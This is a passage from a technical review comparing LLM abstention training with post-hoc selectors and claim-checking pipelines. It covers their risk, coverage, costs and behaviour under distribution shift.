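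Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, set out to fix a weakness of rewards like TruthRL's. A fixed reward for abstaining can be so attractive to a weak model that it stops answering, yet too small to make a strong model abstain at all. UCPO adjusts the incentive as training proceeds. It first calculates the advantages of right and wrong answers without counting the abstentions. It then gives each abstention the advantage of a right answer multiplied by

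γ = W/(U + W) × (1 − U) − R/(R + W) × U,

where R, W and U are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the group. With three right answers, three wrong ones and two abstentions, γ is 0.33, so the update encourages abstaining. With one right answer, one wrong one and six abstentions, γ is −0.34, and the update discourages it.

UCPO also discards any group that doesn't contain both a right and a wrong answer, so here too the model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong.

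Zeng and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. On mathematics, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that were right rose from 19.1% to 28.5%. Fixed rewards of 0.5 or more for abstaining, where a wrong answer earned 0 and a right one earned 1, drove the model toward abstaining on everything. The researchers did not compare results at the same answer rate, so the gain could come partly from answering fewer questions.

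Zhang and colleagues compared the trained models with four confidence estimators. The simplest averages the log-probabilities of the words in the final answer. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True" when prompted to judge whether its answer is true. The other two are semantic entropy, computed here from ten extra answers, and a probe of the model's activations.

They first compared TruthRL with three of these estimators on the original models, and found that the better estimators caught up with it at choosing when to abstain:

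| Method | Justified abstentions (G_dis), average of nine settings |
|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 59.47% |
| P(True) | 74.84% |
| Semantic entropy | 84.64% |
| TruthRL | 84.29% |

The published figures imply that the original models got about 55% of the questions wrong, so even random abstentions would have been justified about 55% of the time. Choosing abstentions by log-probability was barely better than that. Comparing TruthRL only with log-probability would have made TruthRL look far better at abstaining than any selector.

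TruthRL still had a lower mean risk than semantic entropy (26.9% versus 31.3%) because it gave better answers. Its G_ans was positive in all nine settings and averaged 5.07 points.

Qwen2.5-7B's results on TriviaQA resemble the worked example. The original model got about 40% of the questions wrong, and TruthRL answered 72.7% of all the questions. About 86% of TruthRL's abstentions were justified, compared with 87% for the semantic entropy selector. But TruthRL's risk was 16.2%, while the selector's was 22.1%, because training had also improved the answers.

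Zhang and colleagues note that Feng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about classifiers in 2023. The advantage of models that learned to reject difficult cases could come from better classification instead of better rejection.

### Training for accuracy, then selecting

If TruthRL's edge comes from better answers, a selector should catch up once it has better answers to choose from. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained each model with the two-way reward, +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, and then added a selector. They call this TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". These are the mean risks over the nine settings, with every selector set to the coverage of the trained model in its row:

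| Abstention training | Its own risk | Original model, semantic entropy | Original model, probe | Accuracy-trained model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 31.2% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
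| TruthRL, abstention reward +0.5 | 28.1% | 31.4% | 31.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than even selectors on the original models. UCPO did worst on PopQA, where Qwen3-8B trained with UCPO answered 41% of the questions and got 72% of those answers wrong. At the same answer rate, the original model with a selector got 52% wrong.

Accuracy training plus a probe had a lower mean risk than all three methods, 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning, 9.4 lower than UCPO and 1.5 lower than TruthRL. The advantage over TruthRL is much less certain than the other two. The combination had the lower risk in only 17 of 27 comparisons, which covered nine settings with three versions of TruthRL in each. It had the lower risk in all nine comparisons on Qwen3-8B, by an average of five points, but in only eight of 18 on the other two models, where TruthRL's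 mean risk was 0.3 points lower.

The 27 comparisons aren't independent either, because the three versions of TruthRL use the same models and questions. The two approaches are best treated as tied for Qwen2.5 and Llama. The selector's clear win on Qwen3-8B may be related to that model's longer reasoning, but one reasoning model is too few to tell.

Accuracy training raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every setting and lowered the selectors' risk in 81 of 90 comparisons at matched coverage.

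Accuracy training also made some of the models' confidence signals less reliable, especially Llama's. On TriviaQA, at R-Tuning's coverage, Llama's risk with semantic entropy rose from 7.1% before accuracy training to 9.7% after it. With the probe, it fell from 8.2% to 6.0%. The researchers fitted a new probe to the retrained model, so the probe could adapt to the changes, while semantic entropy depends on how much the model's answers vary. A developer who retrains a model should therefore retest its confidence estimator and refit it if possible.

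On a sample of 300 responses, the model that graded the tests agreed with human annotators 91% of the time. In 25 of the 27 disagreements, it marked a right answer wrong, so the true risks are probably somewhat lower than the published ones. This happened about equally often for the original, accuracy-trained and TruthRL models, so the errors probably didn't favour any of them. Still, they affected about 8% of responses, which is a reason to be cautious about a 1.5-point difference.

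### Changing coverage after training

Unlike a selector's threshold, TruthRL's reward for abstaining offers little fine control over coverage. When Zhang and colleagues set this reward to −1, the same as for a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly every question. At −0.9, coverage dropped sharply, and raising the reward further made little difference.

Under the threshold rule, a model that gets a reward of −0.9 for abstaining should answer whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being right. GRPO's rescaling may explain the abrupt drop, because in a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, a gap of 0.1 between their rewards produces the same advantages as a gap of 1.

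The developer could also add a selector to a TruthRL model, but this can only lower its coverage, since the model gives no answer to release when it abstains. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B and a probe. On Natural Questions and PopQA, the combination sometimes beat accuracy training plus a probe at low coverage, but it did worse near TruthRL's own coverage. On TriviaQA, the two performed nearly the same. Abstention training may therefore still help a very cautious system.

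### A second comparison on TriviaQA

Terven and colleagues also compared training a model to abstain with training a selector, using Qwen3-14B and 2,000 test questions from TriviaQA. Their baseline was a P(True) filter, calibrated on 500 other questions. To build the selector, they had the original model answer each of 2,000 training questions four times, then trained a separate copy of the model to predict which of the 8,000 answers were right. They applied the filter and the selector to the same test answers.

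The researchers tested every system at thresholds of 65% and 85%. These are the averages, with utility on the τ scale, where always abstaining scores zero:

| System | Coverage | Risk | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Four reinforcement-learning variants | 27.5% to 46.3% | 22.1% to 31.0% | −0.027 to +0.009 |
| Calibrated P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
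| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |

The learned selector answered more questions than the filter, with lower risk. It raised utility by 0.018, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.010 to 0.026. More labelled data alone doesn't explain the gain, because coverage and risk hardly changed when the researchers used the same 8,000 labels only to adjust the P(True) score. Such an adjustment can change the probabilities but not the order of the answers. The learned selector ordered the answers better, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.78 for P(True).

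Nearly all of the selector's gain in average coverage comes from the 85% threshold, where the filter released only two of the 2,000 answers and the selector released 20.9%, with a risk of 11.3%. The experiment's closest comparison at matched coverage is at the 65% threshold, where both systems answered about 40% of the questions. The selector did clearly better there, with a risk of 16.2% against the filter's 23.0%.

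The reinforcement-learning results do not establish which variant is best. Each of the three changes described earlier improved average utility, but all three confidence intervals included zero. When the reward followed the stated threshold, utility rose in two training runs and fell in the third. All four variants had a much lower risk than the original model, but they answered far fewer questions.

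One of the variants happened to answer 31.0% of the questions, almost the same share as the learned selector. Its risk was 25.7%, against the selector's 14.5%. The variant's short training may explain much of this gap. It trained on 504 questions, against 2,000 for the selector, although its reinforcement learning took much more computing time. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, TruthRL trained on up to 10,000 questions, eight times each, and beat selectors applied to the original model.

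The experiment also covers only one model, with three training runs for each method. Its grading may have helped the selector. A program marked an answer right only if it matched a reference answer after minor normalization. The selector trained on labels made in the same way, so it could have learned partly which wordings match. A review of 150 responses, including some to another dataset, found 40 right answers that the program had marked wrong. Correcting the reviewed labels hardly changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA, but most responses went unreviewed.

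### What is missing for long answers

Both studies grade one short answer to each question. They compare making the decision to answer or abstain outside the model with making it inside. None of their selectors looks anything up, splits an answer into claims, or deletes part of it. A claim-checking pipeline can do all three, so these short-answer results don't show how it would compare with a model trained to leave out doubtful claims.

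A direct test would give both systems the same requests for long answers, let the pipeline search for evidence, and compare their errors when their answers contain the same amount of useful information. No published study seems to do all of this, though several do part of it.

Matching the amount of information is harder than matching coverage, because a model can respond to every request but say less. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), trained versions of Qwen3-4B made more accurate claims, but they also refused about 30% of biography requests, and the trained models generally made fewer claims. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* roughly controls for length by cutting fragments from the ends of ordinary answers until they are as short as HALT's on average. HALT did better than these shortened answers, but cutting off the end of an answer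 is a much weaker baseline than checking its claims.

Counting claims isn't enough either, since a model can pad its answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, instead list the key points a useful answer to each question should cover. They found that strict rewards for supported claims made models cover fewer of these points, while rewarding only coverage of the points led to more unsupported claims. A fair test could therefore compare the share of false claims in answers that cover the same number of key points.

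Most comparisons on long answers cover methods from only one of the two approaches. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) tests chain-of-verification against methods that delete doubtful claims or make them vaguer. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) compare ways of training a model. Their own method, much like TAPS, splits the work between the model and a step outside it. The model learns to attach a confidence to each claim, and a threshold then removes the doubtful ones.

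With this training, the share of correct claims in Llama-3.1-8B's biographies rose from 45.7% to 65.9%. When Liu and Wang trained accuracy and confidence together, the model gave about 95% of its claims a confidence above 0.9, whether or not they were right. Training the two separately produced more useful confidence scores, which also supports keeping the tasks apart. Their comparison doesn't include a pipeline that checks the finished answer against outside evidence.

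An older study, *LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to comparing the two approaches. They trained models to replace doubtful details with statements such as "I am not sure when she was born", and compared this with asking the untrained model to draft an answer and then revise the facts it was unsure of. In Mistral-7B's biographies, 38.8% of the definite claims were right originally, 38.3% after revision and 65.4% after training. They also tested pipelines that rewrite the most doubtful claims, but these pipelines estimate how uncertain each claim is rather than look for evidence.

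The trained model also produced fewer claims. The average biography went from 17.7 right and 27.9 wrong to 12.3 right and 6.5 wrong, plus 6.3 statements of uncertainty. By a rough calculation, a claim-checking pipeline with GauntletScore's average rates would keep about 14.5 of the right claims and 6.4 of the wrong ones from the original text, slightly better than the trained model. But those rates come from a test that supplied the relevant document, so a pipeline that had to search for evidence would probably do worse.

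The best evidence at an equal number of claims comes from Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*. Their monitor uses probes to find claims in Gemma-3-12B's long answers that are probably false. It then prompts the model to keep, correct or retract each one, and inserts the response into the text before the model continues. They also trained the model to make better corrections and retractions, with rewards from other probes.

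The trained model without the monitor made 10% fewer false claims than the original, with almost the same number of claims per answer (63.4 against 63.6). The original model with the monitor made roughly 31% fewer. Using the trained model with the monitor, and choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction, reduced false claims by 58%. Much of this reduction came from the model making fewer errors after a correction appeared in the text.

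In this experiment, external checking worked better than training alone, and combining them worked best. But the monitor reads activations instead of searching for evidence, and the training rewarded the model for correcting and retracting flagged claims. The 10% reduction was a side effect of that training, so a model trained specifically to leave out doubtful claims might achieve a larger reduction without a monitor.

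## What each approach costs

Checking claims one by one adds to the cost of every answer. Most of the cost of abstention training comes up front, and after that the model costs the usual amount to run, whether it answers or declines. Which is cheaper depends mainly on how many answers the model gives before its developer replaces it.

### The work for one biography

A pipeline like SAFE makes four model calls to check each claim in the 30-claim biography: one to rewrite the claim so that it stands alone, one to decide whether it is relevant, one to write a search query and one to judge the results. With one search per claim, that is 120 calls and 30 searches, plus the calls that split the text into claims. Zhao and colleagues point out that SAFE runs the query and search steps five times per claim by default. This raises the totals to 240 and 150.

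The other methods need much less:

| Method | Extra model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE's steps, one search per claim | 120, plus the split | 30 |
| SAFE's default | 240, plus the split | 150 |
| Searching only for uncertain claims, if there are ten | 50, plus the split | 10 |
| Chain-of-verification, one prompt per question | 32 | 0 |
| One-call checking | 1 | One per sentence |
| Five extra samples | 5 biographies and 150 short comparisons, plus the split | 0 |
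| External selector | 1 | 0 |
| Probe | 0 | 0 |
| Model trained to abstain | 0 | 0 |

The figure for uncertain claims assumes that the pipeline first checks all 30 claims against a document it already has, then writes queries for ten of them and checks those again. Chain-of-verification needs one call to write the questions, 30 to answer them and one to rewrite the draft. With repeated sampling, a small model can do the comparisons, so most of the computation goes into writing six biographies instead of one. A probe reuses activations that the model has already computed, but only someone with access to them can use it.

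The number of calls is only a rough guide to the bill, because calls also differ in size. Judging a claim against ten search results takes far more text than answering "When did she retire?"

### Measured time and money

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues compared three pipelines at the prices that OpenAI and a search provider charged at the time. BAFE is their own pipeline, which searches the web only for claims that Wikipedia does not support. They also compared the verdicts on 786 claims with those of human annotators:

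| Pipeline | Time per answer | Cost per answer | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 0.7 minutes | 2.1 cents | 70.0% |
| BAFE | 7.2 minutes | 6.7 cents | 89.3% |
| SAFE | 28.7 minutes | 49.3 cents | 84.5% |

SAFE cost seven times as much as BAFE, and its verdicts matched the annotators' less often. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE's repeated searches often returned duplicates, and they suspect that the extra results distracted the verifier.

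Combining the steps of claim-by-claim checking can save time. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) builds on VeriScore, which needs about 60 model calls and searches for an average answer. VeriScore makes 14 calls to extract claims, one per sentence, then 23 searches and 23 calls to judge the claims. VeriFastScore instead uses each whole sentence as a search query, puts all the results in one prompt with the answer, and has an eight-billion-parameter model list the claims and verdicts in a single call.

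On average, VeriScore took 21.4 seconds to search and 83.0 seconds to run its models, while VeriFastScore took 13.5 and 9.5 seconds. Rajendhran and colleagues report a 6.6-fold speedup, though these averages imply about 4.5-fold. They tested their model on one GH200, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Search costs fell from 1.7 to 1.1 cents per answer.

VeriFastScore is faster than VeriScore but less thorough. With its own search results, it gave the same verdict as VeriScore on 66% of claims, gave a different verdict on 18%, and left out 15%. When one of the researchers read its output for 21 answers, it had omitted claims in 29% of them. In half of those cases, it had extracted claims only from the last few sentences. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, left out 71% of the claims when the researchers prompted it to do the same task without special training. Current models may manage without that training.

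Wang and colleagues counted the calls, searches and tokens that four pipelines used with GPT-4o-mini. These are their averages for the 380 long answers described earlier:

| Pipeline | Model calls | Searches | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 125 | 94 | 35,900 | 23,000 |
| VeriScore | 45 | 34 | 26,800 | 3,900 |
| ElementCheck | 26 | 21 | 21,600 | 3,800 |
| FaStFact | 23 | 5 | 21,300 | 1,500 |

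Wang and colleagues list 125 calls for SAFE on 94 claims. That is far fewer than four per claim, so they probably ran a version that makes fewer calls or counted differently. They also list 57 calls for VeriFastScore, which is hard to reconcile with its one-call design. FaStFact takes little computation partly because it checks less of the answer.

A better model can also make a pipeline use more tokens. With GPT-5.1, VeriScore extracted 53 claims per answer instead of 34, and its total rose from about 31,000 tokens to 53,000. ElementCheck's total rose from about 25,000 to 36,000.

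A newer verifier can catch fewer errors than an older one. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared six verifiers on a small set of medical answers that clinicians had checked. GPT-5.4 caught 26% of the sentences with errors, while Mistral Small 3, an open model with 24 billion parameters, caught 35%.

Judging claims in batches can make each verdict very cheap. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, judges 20 claims per call at $0.95 per 1,000 claims, or about 3 cents for 30. This setup was right on 77% of the 100 original test claims, but 82 of the 100 had support, so a verifier that accepted every claim would have scored at least as well. On a second, adversarial set, this setup was right on 88.5%.

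Searches can be a small or large part of the total cost. At the price Rajendhran and colleagues used, $0.75 per 1,000 queries, 30 searches cost about 2 cents. In *PeopleSearchBench* (2026), which tests tools for finding people, checking the results for one query cost 75 cents in web searches and 11 cents in model judgments.

### Searching only when necessary

If most claims are easy to settle, a pipeline can save money by running searches only for the rest. *FIRE* (2024) lets the verifier rely on its own knowledge and search only when it needs to. With the models of the time, this cut model costs by a factor of 7.6 and search costs by a factor of 16.5, at about the same accuracy. The risk is that the verifier will skip the search for a false claim because it is confident the claim is true.

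Vinod and Erk's pipeline first checks claims against a document instead of the model's memory, and it searched the web for only a minority of claims. A pipeline can also spend less on judging claims by trying a small model first. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), the small model accepts a claim if it is more than 99% confident that the evidence supports it, and passes every other claim to a more expensive model.

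Wang and colleagues tested how much of this rechecking is necessary. Without their rule for identifying complicated sentences, ElementCheck using GPT-4o-mini searched again and rechecked 59% of sentences. Adding the rule reduced this to 21%, and balanced accuracy rose slightly, from 70.5% to 71.3%. With GPT-5.1, the rule reduced the share from 75% to 29%, again with almost no change in balanced accuracy.

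Letting a model decide when to search can also take more computation if it searches again. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared a single search with four adaptive methods, in which a nine-billion-parameter model could ask follow-up questions. On 293 claims, the adaptive methods used two to nine times as many model calls without consistently improving accuracy.

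Those tests used small collections of evidence, where a single search found everything needed for 226 of 228 claims. The researchers then repeated the tests with the full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, but none of the adaptive methods recovered the lost accuracy.

### What training costs

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a three-billion-parameter model to decline questions that lack necessary information and to explain what is missing. They first fine-tuned it on 4,600 examples generated by DeepSeek-V3. They then ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which took about 20 GPU hours on A100s, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. This stage drew on a set of 50,000 pairs, each containing an answerable and an unanswerable version of the same question.

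Fine-tuning takes extra work, but without it the model declined and correctly explained what was missing on only 8.5% of unanswerable questions, compared with 55.1% for the full procedure.

Terven and colleagues timed abstention training and selectors on one NVIDIA GB10, a small desktop machine. Twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours, or about 2 hours each, and three selector runs took 1.9 hours, or about 38 minutes each.

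This comparison still understates the time a selector needs. Preparing the answers for the selectors and filters took another 1.75 hours, and calibrating the three selectors took 15 minutes. A developer who needed only one selector might therefore spend up to 2.5 hours, more than on one reinforcement-learning run. The budgets also differed, since each reinforcement-learning run generated 12,096 responses, while the selectors shared 8,000 answers generated beforehand. Terven and colleagues had planned to use 1,008 questions for reinforcement learning, but halved the number when they projected that the whole experiment would take 89 hours.

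The experiment took 35.4 hours, including pilots and tests as well as the final runs, and earlier phases of the project had taken another 40.5. Producing labels can also take a lot of computation. One version of R-Tuning samples 256 answers per question, which would mean generating 512,000 answers for 2,000 questions.

A claim-checking pipeline may need training too. Training VeriFastScore's model took one to two days on four A100s, or roughly 100 to 200 GPU hours, which is five to ten times as long as Abstain-R1's reinforcement learning. The training data was about 9,000 answers that VeriScore had already checked.

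A verifier that reads only text can check a new model's answers without retraining, although the developer should still test it on those answers. For each new model, the developer has to redo abstention training, train new probes, and at least retest any selector.

### The break-even number of answers

Let F be the extra cost of abstention training, beyond the cost of setting up the pipeline, and let s be the checking cost that it saves per answer. Training pays for itself after

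N = F / s

answers. If the developer replaces the model before it has given N answers, the pipeline is cheaper.

Suppose an A100 costs $2 an hour, which is an assumption and not a quoted price. The 20 GPU hours of reinforcement learning for Abstain-R1 would then cost $40. Using the 2025 prices per answer from Zhao and colleagues, the break-even numbers are in the third column below. The last column uses a made-up but more realistic budget of $10,000, which allows for data, failed runs, testing and staff:

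| Pipeline replaced | Saved per answer | Answers to recover $40 | Answers to recover $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 49.3 cents | 81 | 20,300 |
| BAFE | 6.7 cents | 597 | 149,000 |
| FActScore | 2.1 cents | 1,905 | 476,000 |

If the developer replaces the model every three months, it would need about 1,600 long answers a day to recover $10,000 against BAFE. A popular chatbot would pass that number within minutes, but a hospital's internal assistant might never reach it. If checks cost a tenth as much and training cost the same, the developer would need ten times as many answers.

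These figures only show the scale of the costs. Abstain-R1 did not learn to write biographies, and a larger model would cost much more to train. The formula also assumes that both systems give equally useful answers. Suppose the trained model withholds a useful answer on an additional share u of requests, and each of those answers is worth w. The break-even number becomes

N = F / (s − u × w).

Suppose training saves 6.7 cents per question (s) compared with the pipeline, but the trained model withholds useful answers on an extra 5% of questions (u). If a useful answer is worth $1.34 or more, training never pays for itself, because the value of the lost answers cancels or exceeds the saving. If the pipeline withholds more useful answers than the trained model, the difference adds to training's saving.

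### Costs that the bill leaves out

A reader has to either wait for the pipeline to finish or read text that hasn't been checked yet. *CLAIMGATE* (2026), which checks spoken legal and clinical claims on a local device, takes a median of 1.86 seconds per claim, and the verifier accounts for nearly all of that time. At that speed, checking 30 claims one after another would take about 56 seconds.

Running checks in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of calls. For *PeopleSearchBench*, running eight at a time cut the total time from 4.9 hours to about 1.2. A model trained to abstain can usually show its text as it writes, and a probe can flag a doubtful name almost immediately.

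A system that abstains also withholds some right answers. In the TriviaQA tests by Terven and colleagues, the original model gave about 45 right and 34 wrong answers per hundred questions when told the threshold. With the learned selector, the system gave about 26 right and 4 or 5 wrong, so it avoided about 30 errors but lost about 19 right answers. The best reinforcement-learning variant gave about 22 right and 6 wrong.

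Abstain-R1 declined 20.4% of answerable questions, compared with 18.8% before training. Some of these refusals lost no correct answer, because the model would have answered wrongly. When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for declining an answerable question, the share declined rose to 36.2%. A pipeline that deletes rejected claims also loses useful text. At GauntletScore's average rates, it would remove about four of the 24 true claims in the chemist's biography.

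One benefit of checking claim by claim is that the pipeline can record which claim failed and why. Vinod and Erk's pipeline saves each claim's support score before and after the web search, the evidence with its citations, and an explanation of the verdict. With such a record, an editor can correct one date in a biography without rechecking the rest. VeriFastScore loses part of this benefit because it lists verdicts without reasons. A plain "I don't know" provides even less information, though Abstain-R1 correctly identified what was missing in 81% of its refusals on unanswerable questions.

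Records can also keep a developer from making the wrong repair. In one test by Pavlíček and colleagues, the evidence refuted a claim about Labor Day. The verifier wrote this in its reasoning but gave "supported" as its verdict. An automatic rule then found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

With the small collections of evidence, the single-search pipeline wrongly gave that verdict on 34 claims. The saved evidence was complete for 33 of them, so more searching could have supplied missing evidence for only one. The verifier abstained on 15 of those 33, and an automatic rule overturned its verdict on the other 18.

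## What happens when the questions change

Developers tune both approaches on a sample of questions, but users may ask about something else. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. What breaks depends on what has changed. In this table, a trained decision means either a model trained to abstain or a selector trained to judge a model's answers:

| Change | What may fail in a claim-checking pipeline | What may fail in a trained decision |
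|---|---|---|
| New topic | Splitter, sources, verifier and threshold | The link between confidence and accuracy |
| Rarer subjects | Sources that don't cover them | A threshold set on easier questions |
| Later events | Sources that are out of date | Knowledge fixed during training |
| False premise or missing information | Checks that look only at the answer | A policy that learned other reasons to abstain |
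| New answering model | Threshold, and perhaps the splitter | Whatever it learned from the old model |

Suppose a developer builds a pipeline for biographies and users start asking about chemistry. The splitter may drop the temperature at which a reaction works, because its instructions don't include such conditions. The sources may not cover the reaction, the verifier may misread the units, and the threshold was set using scores for biographical claims. If users instead ask about more obscure chemists, the splitter should work as before, and the main problem is the sources. This is part of the reason FActScore falls so steeply for little-known people.

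To cover recent events, a developer can add newer documents to a claim-checking pipeline without retraining anything. Questions about these events are harder for a model trained to abstain, because nothing in its weights shows that a fact has changed. If the dye works that employed Edith Marlow has been sold since the training data ended, the model may confidently name the old owner.

A pipeline can catch some false premises. If a user asks when Marlow won the Nobel Prize and the model answers "1962", the splitter rewrites this as "Edith Marlow won the Nobel Prize in 1962", which the verifier can reject. Missing information is harder to catch. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. An answer of 100 mg is right for a 20-kilogram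 dog, but no document can show whether it is right for this one. The pipeline would need to check the question separately.

### A selector on harder questions

The selector that Terven and colleagues trained on TriviaQA did well on new questions from the same dataset. They then tested it on 500 questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches, without changing the selector or its calibration:

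| Questions | Threshold | Coverage | Risk | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 65% | 41% | 16.2% | +0.077 |
| TriviaQA | 85% | 20.9% | 11.3% | +0.008 |
| NQ-Open | 65% | 14.7% | 45.7% | −0.016 |
| NQ-Open | 85% | 4.3% | 33.8% | −0.008 |

Averaged over the two thresholds, the selector answered 9.5% of the NQ-Open questions with a risk of 43.0%. Its utility was −0.012, so never answering would have scored higher. At least 85% of the answers that cleared the 85% threshold should have been right, but only 66% were.

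The selector still separated right answers from wrong ones better than the original P(True) score did, with an AUC of 0.787 on NQ-Open against 0.648 for P(True). But a fixed threshold also needs well-calibrated scores.

One likely reason for the gap is that the model knew fewer of the answers. When told the threshold, the original model got about 45% of the TriviaQA questions right but only 15% of the NQ-Open ones. Suppose a selector's scores for right answers follow the same pattern on both sets of questions, and so do its scores for wrong answers. If the share of right answers falls from π to π′, the odds that an answer with a given score is right change to

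new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

If the share of correct answers falls from 50% to 20%, the odds that an answer is right fall to a quarter of their old value. A score of 85% means odds of 5.67 to 1 on the old questions but only 1.42 to 1 on the new ones, which is a probability of 59%. To release only answers that are at least 85% likely to be right, the developer would have to raise the threshold to 96% on the old scale. This shift alone would not change the AUC. In the experiment, though, the selector's AUC fell from 0.852 on TriviaQA to 0.787, so it had also become worse at ranking answers.

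The models trained to abstain didn't transfer well either. All four reinforcement-learning variants scored below zero on NQ-Open. The best one answered 10.0% of the questions with a risk of 48.5%, close to the selector's result. On TriviaQA, at about 31% coverage, the selector's risk was 11 points lower than a trained model's. On NQ-Open the gap was under six points, or about three answers in each run.

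Part of the selector's poor result comes from grading errors. When Terven and colleagues reviewed 75 NQ-Open responses, they found 19 correct answers that the program had marked wrong because the wording differed. Correcting these raised the selector's utility to −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.006. The selector may therefore be about as good as never answering, but the test gives no evidence that it is better.

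Training a selector on some unfamiliar questions might help. Terven and colleagues contrast their selector with an earlier one by Kamath and colleagues, which benefited from examples outside its main dataset.

The confidence estimator that works best on familiar questions may not work best on unfamiliar ones. Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, trained probes to detect mistakes that models make when reading text in images. Probes of a model's hidden states worked best on familiar datasets. Probes of its attention patterns, which show which parts of the input the model draws on, held up better on unfamiliar datasets and beat the best of the other trained methods by 5.8%.

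### Different reasons to abstain

TriviaQA and NQ-Open questions have answers, whether or not the model knows them. AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no answer to give, which Kirichenko and colleagues group into six kinds. The answer may be unknown to anyone, the question may rest on a false premise, or the facts may have changed since training. The answer may also depend on personal opinion, the context may lack a necessary detail, or the user's intention may be unclear.

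The tested models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, so their abstention rates are out of date. The large differences between kinds of question are still instructive. Models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers and almost never on a set of medical questions. Greater accuracy didn't reliably help. More accurate models abstained more often on school mathematics problems with necessary details removed, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since training.

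In the two models that Kirichenko and colleagues could test with and without reasoning training, the training also reduced abstention by an average of 24%. These models sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have some internal signal of whether a problem can be solved, but fail to abstain when it can't. If so, training may only have to teach a model to act on that signal, which should be easier than teaching it to recognize a new kind of flaw.

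Liang and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Their base model declined only 9.4% of the unanswerable questions in their own test. With five worked examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, it declined 59.2% without any training. After the full Abstain-R1 training, it declined 68.1%.

That test draws on the same AbstentionBench datasets as the training examples, so it says little about transfer. Liang and colleagues also used two benchmarks that the model had not seen in training:

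| Test | Unanswerable questions declined, before and after | Answerable questions declined, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Their own test | 9.4% → 68.1% | 18.8% → 20.4% |
| Abstain-QA | 30.0% → 40.1% | 15.3% → 16.8% |
| SelfAware | 82.3% → 91.4% | Not reported |

The gain on Abstain-QA is good evidence of transfer, because the model declined many more unanswerable questions and hardly any more answerable ones, but the gain is only about a sixth as large as on the familiar test. The SelfAware result is weaker evidence, because a model that declined every question would have scored 100%.

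### When abstention did not transfer

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on TimeQA, whose questions ask what was true at a particular time. In one example, GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre when asked who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. The right response was "No Answer", because her marriage had ended in 1965. Zhou and colleagues then tested the trained models on subjects unrelated to dates.

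These are the results on SQuAD, a reading test in which the passage does not answer some of the questions. It contained 1,531 unanswerable questions, and all the training in the table used the easier half of TimeQA:

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 1,266 | 1,047 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 1,052 | 665 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 4 |
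| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 193 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 1,062 | 330 |

After reinforcement learning, the small model almost stopped abstaining. The same happened on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text. Zhou and colleagues conclude that abstention is hard to transfer to new domains.

Fine-tuning had more mixed results. The larger model declined 869 more of SQuAD's unanswerable questions, but also 311 more of the answerable ones. On HellaSwag, it declined 26 more unanswerable questions and 90 more answerable ones, so most of the extra refusals were mistakes. The training may have worked better on SQuAD because, as with TimeQA, the model has to notice that a passage lacks the answer.

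The reward helps explain the result of reinforcement learning. Leaving out a bonus for correct formatting, a correct "No Answer" earned 1 point, an answer to an answerable question earned up to 2, and everything else earned 0. Let u be the share of unanswerable questions and s the average reward for answering an answerable one. Always answering then earns (1 − u)s and always abstaining earns u, so answering is the better of these two policies when

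s > u / (1 − u).

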